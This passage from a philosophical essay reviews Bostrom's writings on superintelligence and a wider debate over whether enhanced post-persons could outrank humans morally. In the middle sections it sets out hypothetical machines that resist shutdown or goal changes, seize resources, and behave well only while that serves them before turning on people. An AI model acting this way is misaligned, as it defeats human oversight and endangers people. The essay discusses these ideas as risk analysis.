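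Rubin used nearly the same comparison against Moravec. But an adult has many more plans and commitments than a baby, so an adult can lose more in a transformation. Bostrom accepts a version of this point. If Bloggs's deepest commitment is to his wife, and she very much wants him not to become posthuman, then becoming one might be bad for him overall. Bostrom claims only that most people could benefit from some version of the change.

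In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2010) writes as the reader's possible future self. "I hope you will become me," this self says, comparing the reader to a waxing crescent and itself to the full moon that follows. The successor Bostrom welcomes in these writings is a much improved version of the reader. A machine that took the reader's place would not give the reader the life the letter describes.

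### A rich society with nobody in it

A year before the article on dignity, Bostrom published a much gloomier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In it, he considers what would happen if minds could copy themselves and nobody controlled which kinds multiplied. These might be artificial minds or uploads, which are human minds run on computers from a copy of the brain's structure.

Software can copy itself very quickly, so the minds that earned the most for the least expense would soon outnumber the rest. Human beings feel, play and fall in love because brains that did so left more descendants in the conditions our ancestors faced, but those conditions would no longer hold. An upload might find it cheaper to hire a specialised program for arithmetic than to do it itself, and later do the same for planning or judging other people's motives, much as a company contracts out its accounts.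 Uploads that kept a whole human-like mind would have higher costs, and the others would crowd them out.

Consciousness may depend on one mind doing many of these things together. If it does, contracting them out might eventually remove consciousness, even while the whole system became more intelligent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines the result as a "Disneyland without children", a civilisation with science and industry far beyond ours and nobody in it whose welfare matters.

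Bostrom presents this as a possibility. Consciousness may turn out to be necessary for the most productive kinds of thinking, or may simply accompany them, and evidence about consciousness in machines would bear on which is true. But the argument is a serious problem for Moravec, who expected competition among the Exes to turn dead matter into thought and was glad of it. Competition selects for traits that give an advantage, and consciousness may not be one of them.

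Competition could also go wrong in a less extreme way, by leaving conscious minds that do nothing but work. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) considers whether an uploaded worker would enjoy such a life or suffer. He warns readers not to settle this by imagining how they would feel if they worked constantly and never saw their families again, because the worker might feel quite differently. So a world that would be terrible for us might be pleasant for its inhabitants, though nobody could count on that.

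In 2004, Bostrom proposed global coordination strong enough to stop the kinds of mind we don't want from outcompeting the rest. He thought this might require a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level of decision-making. A singleton would have its dangers, since nobody could correct a bad one. But Bostrom's proposal is almost the opposite of Moravec's, which was to leave competition in space unregulated.

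### Why a very intelligent machine could want anything

A superintelligence with no rivals wouldn't be under this competitive pressure. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives two arguments for why it could be dangerous anyway, and he repeats them in *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The skills that would help a machine cure malaria would also help it count the grains of sand on a beach, and improving the skills doesn't change what the machine uses them for. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated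 goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom gives several reasons why a very intelligent machine might keep counting sand, though many people's first reaction is that it would realise this is pointless and find something better to do. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, a machine could learn everything about ethics and still want to count sand. If Hume was wrong, the machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral knowledge, or it might plan brilliantly without ever understanding the moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at arranging for all his suffering to happen on Tuesdays.

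The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The goals real machines will have depend on how people make them. If designers knew how to give a machine humane goals, or copied the brain of a decent person without corrupting its values, the result might be benign. Bostrom adds that it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal than one with anything like human values. Much of the worry depends on this engineering claim, which he does little to defend in the paper.

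### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

Bostrom's second argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that we can predict some of what a superintelligence would do even if we know almost nothing about its final goal. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It will calculate more digits if it keeps running and keeps this goal, so it has reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal. It also has reason to improve its intelligence and technology and to acquire more matter and energy for building computers. Nearly every other long-term goal provides the same reasons, so a machine could resist interference and gather resources without feeling fear or greed.

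A modest goal may not prevent this. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the machine would have no reason to stop unless checking interfered with another of its goals. Self-copying spacecraft would make resources very easy to acquire, because one successful launch could lead to the settlement of a large part of the universe. Bostrom pictures a sphere of infrastructure growing outwards from the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light. Moravec and Kurzweil hoped for something very similar and assumed that thought worth having would fill it, but in Bostrom's version it might contain nothing except the digits of pi.

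Bostrom notes in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources" to such a machine. While people could still stop it, cooperating with them might be the best way for it to get its digits, but it would destroy them if it came to expect more digits from doing so. A machine may therefore have behaved well so far only because good behaviour still suited its purpose.

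Bostrom qualifies the argument in several places. A machine might act differently if it had equally powerful rivals or lacked the technology to make expansion easy. Its makers might also manage to arrange things so that helping people remained the best way for it to achieve its goals. He concludes that there is a danger in relying on this, a weaker claim than that every superintelligence would kill us.

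*The Superintelligent Will* came out in May 2012, six months before Sparrow's commentary, and contains the word that Sparrow used against Bostrom. In it, Bostrom writes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values we associate with wisdom, or that one with a harmless-sounding goal will leave us alone. He had also published *The Future of Humanity*, which considers extinction, repeated collapse and a long plateau as possible futures alongside posthumanity. Sparrow mentioned Bostrom only in passing, so he understandably didn't look further. But his remark was already wrong about Bostrom's views in 2012, and *The Future of Human Evolution* shows that it would have been wrong in 2005 as well.

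### If everything goes well

Bostrom's warnings have never been calls for humanity to stay as it is. He ends *Superintelligence* by calling the reduction of existential risk, meaning risk that threatens to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, our main moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular point of view. In the same sentence he looks forward to a "compassionate and jubilant" use of the universe's resources. He urges caution partly because he thinks there is so much to lose.

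Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that advanced AI has been developed safely. The Economist, in *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, describes two of its scenarios. In the first, machines can do all economically valuable work at almost no cost. In the second, they are also better than people at things people might have expected to keep for themselves, such as bringing up children. Bostrom argues that human life could still be very good. People could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, set themselves artificial goals as game players do, and take part in traditions that need human participants.

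Bostrom contemplates this kind of obsolescence fairly calmly. Machines surpass people here without replacing them, since the people are still there and the machines work for their benefit. Parenting seems the hardest case for him. If a machine would raise a child better, a father who insists on doing it himself seems to put his own satisfaction before his child's good. He could answer that being brought up by its own father is part of what is good for a child, but then the machine can't do the whole job better.

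A working paper of the same year, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, comes closer to saying that humans should defer. It suggests that very powerful beings, such as the superintelligences of distant civilisations, may already exist, and that we may have reason to build a superintelligence that would respect their shared norms. On this view, it could be arrogant to insist that human values must prevail everywhere. Bostrom has also written with Carl Shulman about how humans and digital minds might share resources. But sharing resources or respecting others' norms falls far short of giving up humanity's place in the universe.

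### The risky operation

In 2005 Bostrom wanted the makers of superintelligence to show that launching it would be safer than the alternative. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how bad the alternative is. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great advance in medicine everyone now alive will die too. He therefore compares the decision to build superintelligence to a patient's decision about a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

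His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they could expect to live for roughly 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everybody. Launching then increases life expectancy if

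(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This startling figure depends mostly on the assumption that people would live another 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, they would live another 60 years instead, and the threshold would fall to 33%. The model also rates a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years as slightly better than a certainty of living another 40, a gamble very few people would take. In later versions of the model, Bostrom gives each additional year less value, and he reports that high risks are often still worth accepting.

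He also allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. People die during the delay, so the best launch date depends on how large the risk is and how fast it is falling. In his model, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the initial risk is low. At higher risks it is usually better to wait, typically for less than ten years. Long delays make most sense when safety improves at a moderate to slow pace, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves at all. When the risk is extreme and isn't falling, the best choice is never to launch. Caring less about the distant future tends to lengthen the best delay, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better tends to shorten it. For many settings of the model, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full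 deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

All of this takes what Bostrom calls a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. If everyone died, the model would count the years they had lost but not the generations who would never be born. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which found that from an impersonal point of view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that finding the best timeline all things considered would require taking other important factors into account.

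Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is a little harsh, since the paper recommends delay under some assumptions and warns that it leaves things out. But the abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and someone who wanted to speed up AI development could quote that without misrepresenting the model, though they would have to ignore the preface.

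A critic repeating Sparrow's complaint today would therefore have better evidence than he had in 2012. They could reasonably say that Bostrom is now more willing to run the risk, at least when he counts only the people who are already alive, but not that he wants machines to take our place. He recommends developing superintelligence for humanity's sake, so the project would have failed if humanity died and machines inherited the Earth.

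## Can any being count for more than a person?

Even if our successors surpassed us at everything, they might not outrank us morally. Buchanan thought that no being is likely to have a higher moral status than a person.

### Buchanan's threshold

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Agar explains this by contrasting it with wealth. More money always makes someone wealthier, but once a being has the capacity for practical reason, reasoning better doesn't make it more of a person. Buchanan calls the resulting principle, that all persons have the same moral status, the moral equality assumption.

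The assumption fits our ordinary judgements. A careful judge is much better at practical reason than a man who keeps lending money to the same dishonest cousin, but we would be appalled if a hospital let the man die first for that reason.

Buchanan thinks the same would hold far above the present human range. If engineers improved someone's practical reason, he writes, "the result presumably would be an enhanced person" rather than a being with a higher status. The sheep with a human mind gained status because the engineers took it across the threshold, which a person has already crossed.

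He doesn't claim to have proved that a higher status is impossible, and he warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence". But he finds his opponents' claim unconvincing until they describe the higher threshold. This is a reasonable demand. An ordinary sheep can't give a reason or ask for one. To show that some being could be as far above us as we are above the sheep, an opponent has to name something we lack and explain why it matters. Agar imagines enhanced people who can absorb all twenty volumes of the *Oxford English Dictionary* in minutes. We can easily picture that, but it is hard to see why it would give anyone a stronger right to life.

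Some philosophers object to any threshold of this kind. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that the line is bound to be arbitrary, because two beings with almost identical minds can fall on opposite sides of it and differ enormously in status. A 2025 paper, *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, proposes that crossing the line makes only a moderate difference, and that large differences between beings on opposite sides come from their distance from it. On this view, there is no principled way to hold that all persons are equal and also superior to animals.

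If distance mattered above the threshold too, a being far beyond us would outrank us. But the judge would also slightly outrank the man with the cousin, which few people would accept. Anyone who wants to keep human equality therefore has a reason to keep some kind of threshold, and the dispute is then whether there could be a higher one.

### The Spanish classes

Agar thinks a being could count for more than a person. He imagines a school that tests people's Spanish and places them in an introductory, intermediate or advanced class. Some intermediate students barely qualified for their class and others narrowly missed the advanced one, but they are all taught together. A student can improve a fair amount and stay in the intermediate class, but one who improves a lot moves up.

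Agar calls the line between two such classes a weak threshold. He takes the idea from Thomas Douglas's taxonomy of the ways moral status might rise with mental capacity, which Douglas discusses in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013). Beyond a weak threshold, moderate gains in the relevant capacities don't change a being's status, but larger gains may raise it. Beyond a strong threshold, no gain changes it. Only the last threshold on a scale can be strong, so the lines between the Spanish classes must be weak.

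Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that practical reason could be scored, that a being needed at least 40 points to be a person, and that all existing persons scored between 40 and 100. Let a person who scores 50 have a status of 1.

| How status varies with capacity | Person scoring 50 | Person scoring 100 | Enhanced being scoring 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 | 2 | 20 |
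| Strong threshold at 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak threshold at 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

McMahan mentions a proportional view and says he knows of nobody who holds it. Human equality rules it out. But the strong and weak thresholds give the same result for every human being, and differ only about the being who scores 1,000. We therefore can't use our judgements about the judge and the man with the cousin to determine which kind of threshold personhood is.

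Buchanan's moral equality assumption covers every possible person, so it goes well beyond the cases that make it attractive. He needs a further reason to think that persons with capacities far greater than ours would have the same moral status as we do.

The school analogy also gives no reason to think that moral status rises. Teachers offer an advanced class because some students can use lessons that the others couldn't follow, and with more classrooms they might divide the same students into five classes. Moral statuses can't depend on convenience in that way. Agar recognises that a weak threshold only allows for a higher status, and he argues separately, from the levels of status we already know, that one probably exists.

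### More than inviolable

Another difficulty is that persons may already seem to have the strongest possible protection. If they are inviolable, meaning that nobody may ever sacrifice them for the benefit of others, post-persons cannot have stronger protection.

McMahan answers that hardly anyone believes persons are inviolable in this absolute sense. Most people who think it wrong to kill an innocent person would allow it if nothing else could stop the murder of a very large number of others. Agar thinks that if a nuclear reactor were about to destroy a town, it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few of the plant's workers to prevent the disaster. He calls cases like this supreme emergencies.

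McMahan also argues that absolute prohibitions are a mistake, using torture as his example. An act very slightly milder than the mildest torture doesn't count as torture. Someone who held that torture is absolutely wrong would have to allow that act when it was needed to prevent a great catastrophe, but forbid the mildest torture even to prevent a far worse one. A trivial difference between the two acts would then determine whether it was permissible to save thousands of lives.

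Ebert's objection to mental thresholds has the same form. It is awkward for McMahan, whose own account of the wrongness of killing relies on such a threshold. McMahan has suggested an intermediate status to make the jump less abrupt, but Ebert argues that this doesn't solve the problem.

If inviolability isn't absolute, it can have degrees, and supra-persons could have more of it than persons do. McMahan assumes, for the sake of argument, that we may kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save about 1,000 others from wrongful killing. He thinks it might take 1,100 or even 2,000 to justify killing one supra-person. On the higher figure, we may kill a person but not a supra-person to save 1,000 people, and we may kill either to save 2,000. Fewer lives might also be enough when those saved are supra-persons. McMahan finds it plausible that we could kill one person to save only 950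 of them, or 900.

His numbers don't isolate moral status, because he also supposes that supra-persons live much longer than we do and can be much happier. Somebody with five good centuries ahead loses more by dying than somebody with forty years, so we could accept all of his figures and still think that everyone has the same status. To test for status alone, we would have to give the post-person the same remaining years and happiness as the mere person, and then ask whether it should still take 2,000 lives to justify killing the post-person. Many people would probably feel much less sure that it should.

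### What might we lack?

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that just having more of our present capacities wouldn't raise anyone's status. But he points out that the capacities that set us apart from animals, such as self-consciousness, emerged when evolution improved several lesser ones together. Enhancement might produce new capacities in the same way.

One of his candidates is libertarian free will, the power to make choices that earlier causes don't settle. Many people think this power is what raises humans above animals, but many philosophers doubt that we have it. Supra-persons might have it. But if high status depends on this power and we lack it, we were never above the threshold, and there could still be only one threshold.

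McMahan's other candidate is the ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. This is a better answer to Buchanan's challenge, because we can understand roughly what the ability is, we know we don't have it, and it is obviously relevant to morality. A surgeon with this ability would know exactly what pain she was asking a patient to bear. But it is less clear why the ability should entitle her to more protection than the patient. Buchanan makes much the same reply to DeGrazia's description of post-persons, saying that they would be more admirable than us without having a higher status.

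Schwitzgebel suggests that the missing capacity might be one we can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency. Someone who thinks moral status depends on only one thing can reject this possibility. But if several capacities contribute to moral status, we have no clear reason to believe that human beings have them all. This is a fair reason to keep an open mind, though it can't provide the description Buchanan asks for.

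He also describes an AI person that can split into a hundred copies and later merge them again. If each person counts once, it is unclear whether the AI should count as one, a hundred or something in between. We might sometimes give it more weight than a single human being, even though none of the copies outranks anybody. Buchanan's threshold doesn't help here, because it determines only how much each person counts, not how many persons there are.

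### Respect and interests

DeGrazia tries to describe post-persons without relying on any mysterious capacity. He imagines that by 2145 careful genetic modification has produced a population who typically speak ten to twelve languages and remember their early childhoods clearly. They notice how their upbringing biases them, reach correct moral judgements under pressure, and treat weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They regard us as "haphazard moral agents". DeGrazia argues that they would be about as justified in thinking they outrank us as we are in thinking we outrank animals.

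He criticizes what he calls the Respect Model, which holds that every sentient being has some moral status, but persons have a higher one because of capacities such as accountability. On this model, we may use animals humanely if the benefits are large enough, but persons have rights that hold in all but the most extreme circumstances. Most people believe something like this.

DeGrazia objects that accountability comes in degrees. We can expect a well-trained dog to come when called and not to bite family friends, and a small child not to hit other children, so both are slightly accountable for what they do. If the dog has a lower status because it is so much less accountable than we are, then the people of 2145 could say the same about us.

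Buchanan replies that dogs entirely lack the capacity to be accountable for reasons. When a being has this capacity, we have to reason with it instead of manipulating it, we may coerce it only under certain conditions, and we may hold it responsible for what it does. He can't see how having more of the capacity could make a comparable difference.

This is the most persuasive part of his case. If a neighbour parks across your drive, you can explain why he shouldn't, and he can defend himself or apologise. His dog can learn to stay off the drive, but it can't dispute the rule. A post-person might defend the parking far more cleverly than the neighbour, but you would owe both of them a hearing for the same reason, which is that they can argue with you about the rule.

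Buchanan also presents DeGrazia with a dilemma. If DeGrazia gives up thresholds, there will be indefinitely many moral statuses, and some existing people will outrank others. If he keeps thresholds, he has to say where the higher one is, and "vastly more reliable than us" doesn't specify a point.

In his reply to the commentaries, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, DeGrazia concedes that Buchanan makes a decent case about dogs, but he asks why accountability for reasons should be the only property that counts. He finds awareness of oneself over time, agency and symbolic thought just as plausible, and these come in various forms and degrees. He calls Buchanan's choice "somewhat arbitrary and perhaps ad hoc".

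DeGrazia is right that Buchanan hasn't excluded these alternatives, because explaining why accountability matters doesn't show that nothing else could matter as much. But DeGrazia would still have to explain why a being with much more of one of the other capacities would count for more. For example, someone with an unusually detailed memory of their own life doesn't count for more than someone who has forgotten most of theirs.

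### Would equal status protect us?

DeGrazia tentatively prefers to drop levels of moral status rather than defend a higher status for post-persons, and to accept what he calls the Interests Model. On this model, all sentient beings have moral status because they have interests, and none has a higher status than another. We can still treat them differently when their interests differ. He discusses a sinking lifeboat with four people and a dog, where everyone will drown unless one of them goes overboard. On this model, the dog should go because it has less to lose by dying, not because it has a lower status.

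He counts it as an advantage of the Interests Model that post-persons wouldn't outrank us. Douglas doubts in his commentary that this would help us much. One being can be owed more than another because its interests weigh more, or because it has more interests or stronger ones. The Interests Model rules out only the first reason, and Douglas expects that beings like the people of 2145 would have many more interests than we do, and significantly stronger ones.

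Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that would give a human being 40 more years of life or a post-person 400 more, with every year equally good. A doctor who gives everyone's years the same weight will give the drug to the post-person. If the lifeboat held four post-persons and one human being, the reasoning that justified throwing the dog overboard would justify throwing the human being overboard. Douglas has similar worries about institutions. It might be right for unenhanced people to go without basic medical treatment so that enhanced people could have sophisticated treatment, or enhanced people might have stronger claims to political influence.

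Our safety would depend on what equal status includes. If it means only that equal interests get equal weight, it would be right to sacrifice one of us whenever others gained more in total than that person lost. We might then be safer under the Respect Model, even with post-persons above us, provided the gap was as small as the one in McMahan's example. Equal status could also include a strong right not to be killed for the benefit of others. That right would protect us from post-persons and cows from us, but it would not entitle anyone to the drug.

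Douglas also objects to treating the model's reassuring implication, that no being could outrank us, as a reason to believe it. Being outranked would be bad for us, so we naturally hope it's impossible, but our hope has no bearing on whether it is. DeGrazia himself thinks an account of moral status should not rely on intuitions distorted by self-serving bias. Douglas has some sympathy for the Interests Model, but he thinks we need other reasons to accept it.

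McMahan is similarly suspicious of a single threshold with all of us above it and all animals below, which he finds "too congenial to be true". This is a good reason to examine Buchanan's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. A defendant has a selfish motive to claim innocence and may still be innocent. Post-persons would also have a selfish motive to conclude that there is a threshold that they meet and we don't.

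### How a new threshold might appear

Sparrow argues that a higher threshold could appear whether we start from interests or from practical reason.

Utilitarians base moral status on interests, but some still separate persons from many animals on the grounds that adult humans can want to go on living and many animals can't form this desire. On this account, a new capacity created a new interest, which established a threshold. Sparrow suggests that another threshold could arise in the same way if post-persons were telepathic, lived for hundreds of centuries or felt pleasures we can't imagine.

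These examples don't all support Sparrow equally well. Living for hundreds of centuries would mostly give post-persons more of an interest we already have. Telepathy might create a new kind of interest, such as an interest in never being cut off from other minds. A telepath might find solitude unbearable in a way we couldn't understand, and that would be a strong reason not to isolate one. But a new interest doesn't always bring a higher status. A person with no sense of smell has no interest in perfume, yet doesn't count for less than the rest of us. Sparrow would need to explain why the telepath's interest was more like wanting to live than like enjoying perfume.

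Sparrow's other suggestion concerns practical reason. What we accept as reasoning, or as a justification, depends on our way of life and on what we think of as normal ability. Buchanan had considered that post-persons might cooperate in ways too demanding for us, and so might have additional civil and political rights. Sparrow adds that post-persons might come to hold one another to account within this system, and that taking part in it could become their test of whether someone can reason at all.

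He compares this with how we treat children, who can give reasons for what they do but don't reason well enough for us to count them as persons. Beings who lived for 100,000 years might think we can't sustain a thought long enough to reason properly, and beings who communicated directly from brain to brain might struggle to see our complaints as moral claims.

In a way this is worse for us than a status above personhood, because Buchanan's principle that all persons are equal would still be true, but we would no longer be persons. Buchanan could answer that failing such a test shows only that we can't keep up with post-persons, just as someone who can't follow a discussion in Mandarin may still be able to reason. If we could tell a post-person why they shouldn't flood our valley, and could understand the reply, we would have the capacity he thinks matters. Sparrow's argument requires the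 post-persons to be right about us, and we might be unable to check whether they are, because we might not be able to follow their reasons.

The comparison with children is also less alarming than it sounds. Almost nobody thinks we may sacrifice a six-year-old more readily than an adult. One explanation is that the child will become a person, but that wouldn't protect us, since we would never become post-persons. Most people also think it would be wrong to sacrifice adults with severe cognitive limitations, who have no prospect of meeting the standard for practical reason. If they are right, a being can fall short of that standard and keep its protection, but then practical reason can't be the only thing that gives human beings their high status.

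## Do the known levels of moral status point to a higher one?

Buchanan asked anyone who believes in a status above personhood to describe it, and McMahan, DeGrazia and Sparrow each tried. Agar thinks we should expect this to be very difficult. He argues that persons couldn't properly describe a higher status even if there were one, but that we can still infer that one probably exists.

### Why we might be unable to describe it

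Sometimes we can't imagine a thing because it is impossible. Nobody, however intelligent, could imagine or find a proof that the square root of 2 is a ratio of whole numbers. Agar admits that a status above personhood might also be impossible, but he has another explanation for our failure to imagine it.

On the Kantian account, a being is a person because it can do a certain kind of reasoning. Suppose post-persons owe their higher status to some further kind of reasoning. Agar argues that if we properly understood this reasoning, we could do it, and would then be post-persons ourselves. Even if we did it slowly and made mistakes, other post-persons would have to accept us as their moral equals. So anyone who lacks the status will also lack a proper understanding of what it requires.

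By "understanding" Agar means more than being able to repeat a conclusion. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable. Many people can report this result, but someone who understands the proof should be able to work through its key steps with pencil and paper. Similarly, we might notice that post-persons kept avoiding suffering by shifting it onto us, and have no idea how they justified it. In his reply to his critics, Agar argues that a mouse that understood why persons outrank mice would be capable of practical reason, so it would be a person.

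But someone who can't follow Gödel's proof can still state the theorem it proves. Likewise, we can identify an ability we lack, as McMahan did with the direct experience of other people's mental states. A mouse can't do this, because it can't discuss abilities at all. This supports Sparrow's view that post-persons are easier to conceive of than Agar allows.

Agar could answer that we may be able to describe an ability and still fail to see why it raises anyone's status. That would help him with an earlier dilemma, which Buchanan put to DeGrazia in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2011). Agar could still hold that moral status has thresholds while admitting that he doesn't know where the higher one is, because on his view nobody below it should expect to know.

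This explanation removes an objection, but it isn't evidence that a higher status exists. Agar accepts that our cluelessness is compatible both with the possibility of post-persons and with their impossibility. If we would be equally clueless either way, then being clueless should not change anyone's opinion. Suppose instead that, if there were a higher status, we would have had a 20% chance of finding a convincing description of it by now. Someone who began by thinking a higher status as likely as not should then lower their estimate to

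(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

So the lack of a description may count slightly against post-persons, though by less than Buchanan's challenge suggests.

### From rocks to post-persons

For positive evidence, Agar turns to the levels of moral status that we already know. His argument has four steps:

1. Many philosophers recognise at least three levels. Rocks have zero moral status, sentient non-persons such as sheep and toads have some, and persons have more.
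2. Practical reason has no upper limit. Knowledge of English has one, because nobody could know more English than all its speakers put together. Mathematics has no such limit, and Agar thinks practical reason is more like mathematics.
3. We have found three levels within the range of mental powers that we know directly. It is therefore unlikely that the limitless range above us contains no others.
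4. Beings whose practical reason was far enough above ours would therefore probably recognise a higher status. They would understand morality better than we do, so we should defer to them.

Agar calls this argument "moderately strong" and compares it with the reasoning behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. We know of only one planet with intelligent life, but there are many billions of others, and our own existence shows that the laws of nature probably don't rule such life out. He thinks his own argument is stronger because it starts from three observed cases rather than one.

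Sparrow called the inductive argument a significant advance. Persson accepted its conclusion, and Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, was sympathetic to it. But Douglas and Persson were writing to dispute Agar's other main claim, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the induction is good.

### Are there really three cases?

The comparison with extraterrestrial life supports Agar less than he thinks. Earth has intelligent life, which proves that such life is possible. Rocks, sheep and persons are not examples of a status above personhood, so they do not prove in the same way that one is possible.

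Three cases can be enough to support a prediction about a fourth. A chemist who has melted one sample of pure copper can predict the temperature at which the next will melt, because she knows that samples of an element are alike in this respect. Without such knowledge, even a longer series can mislead. By 1600, mathematicians had general formulas, using only arithmetic and roots, for equations whose highest power was *x*, *x*², *x*³ or *x*⁴. They could reasonably have expected one for *x*⁵, but Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that there isn't one, even though the powers go on for ever.

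We are in a worse position than the chemist, since we don't know why moral status would rise again. *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?* argues that Agar's induction fails, and that induction in general tells us little about how likely post-persons are without an account of what the higher status would be like. If that is right, Agar's two arguments conflict, because the induction requires an account of the higher status and his explanation of our ignorance implies that we can't have one.

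It is also doubtful whether rocks belong in the series. Agar includes them deliberately and contrasts them with the concept of roundness. If somebody told you to sacrifice either a person or roundness, you wouldn't know what they were asking, but if the choice were between a person and a rock, the answer would be easy. So we can compare rocks with persons, but rocks still have no moral standing. The step from a rock to a sheep is from something that doesn't count in its own right to something that does. Only the step from a sheep to a person is from a being that counts to one that counts for more, as the step from persons to post-persons would be, so the series contains just one precedent for the change Agar predicts.

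Agar's reply refers to "many" statuses up to and including persons, and he might find more precedents by giving toads, sheep and apes separate statuses. But if he divides animals finely enough to get a long series, their status starts to look like a sliding scale. He would then have to explain why the scale should stop at persons, who are all equal, and resume somewhere above them.

### More of the same, or something new?

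Different capacities also separate the levels. A sheep outranks a rock because it can feel. A person outranks a sheep, on the Kantian account, because a person can reason about what to do. Neither rocks nor sheep have practical reason in Buchanan's sense, so that capacity alone gives a single threshold, between beings that have it and beings that don't. Agar's three levels therefore don't lie along the limitless range in his second step, which is a range of improvements in practical reason.

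Schwitzgebel's example of sea turtles offers a better way to continue the series. A turtle may have the capacity for pleasure and pain but not the capacity to consider and follow ethical norms. Humans have both, and the capacity we can't conceive of would be a third. Each level then adds a new kind of capacity, so it is irrelevant that practical reason can always improve, because having more of one capacity isn't the same as having another. Agar could reply that enough improvement eventually produces a new kind of capacity, as McMahan suggested it did when self-consciousness evolved. That may be true, but it is a claim about how minds develop and needs its own evidence.

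On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, persons are beings who can have desires about their own desires. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has this capacity. Neiders suggests that someone could get much better at examining what he wants without becoming a different kind of being. Neiders leaves open whether practical reason is similar.

The claim that practical reason has no upper limit is uncertain. If Sparrow is right that what counts as practical reasoning depends on our way of life, then practical reasoning is more like English than Agar supposes, since both depend on what a community does. Sparrow's own way of reaching a higher threshold would still be possible, but it wouldn't need the induction.

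Hauskeller's objection is more basic. He thinks ascribing a moral status to something is mostly a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. A rock has zero status because it can't feel or think, so nothing we do to it affects it. On this view, counting the statuses we have named won't help us predict another, because we would first have to find the difference in capacity it stood for. We might well still name a higher status if we met beings who differed from us in some important way, but Hauskeller sees no sufficient reason to expect that of radically enhanced humans.

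Even if moral status does change again, it might not rise. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that moral status depends on vulnerability. Radically enhanced people might be able to control their mental states directly, turning down pain or grief at will, which would make them less vulnerable than we are and so lower in status. It is hard to see how this view explains why a person has higher moral status than a sheep, since sheep also seem vulnerable. But Gray's proposal shows that Agar takes a lot for granted when he assumes the next change will be in the same direction as the last.

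### Deferring to better minds

Agar relies on the judgement of superior minds because he thinks we can't assess a higher moral status ourselves. He says it still seems absurd to him that 0.999…, with endless nines, equals 1, but he believes it because people who are better at mathematics tell him so. He thinks we should similarly trust enhanced beings' sincere judgements about moral status. In support, he cites the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that true moral claims are the ones people would accept if they were ideally rational and informed. Enhanced beings would not meet that ideal, but they would be closer to it than we are.

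Wasserman objects that this puts too much faith in moral expertise. Agar treats moral truths as if experts will eventually discover them by reasoning, as they do mathematical truths. Wasserman finds this extreme even for a moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral facts to discover. He points out that Smith appeals only to the gradual agreement people have reached on matters such as slavery, workers' and women's rights, and democracy.

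Slavery and women's rights are awkward examples for Agar, because in both cases people came to see that a supposed difference in status wasn't real. If we extrapolate, we might expect better minds to recognise fewer ranks among persons than we do, rather than add one. This induction is weak, but it rests on about as many cases as Agar's.

The mathematical example also differs from the moral one in that a sceptic can check that 0.999… equals 1. If *x* is 0.999…, then 10*x* is 9.999…, and subtracting *x* leaves 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. Even someone who finds this unconvincing can see that mathematicians have been right about many other things and gain nothing by deceiving us about this. If post-persons told us that they outranked us, we couldn't check their conclusion, and they would benefit if we believed it. Wasserman doubts that they would be likely to reach it in good faith. They might also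 be sincere but mistaken, since a being can be brilliant at planning and poor at ethics, as Bostrom argued about machines.

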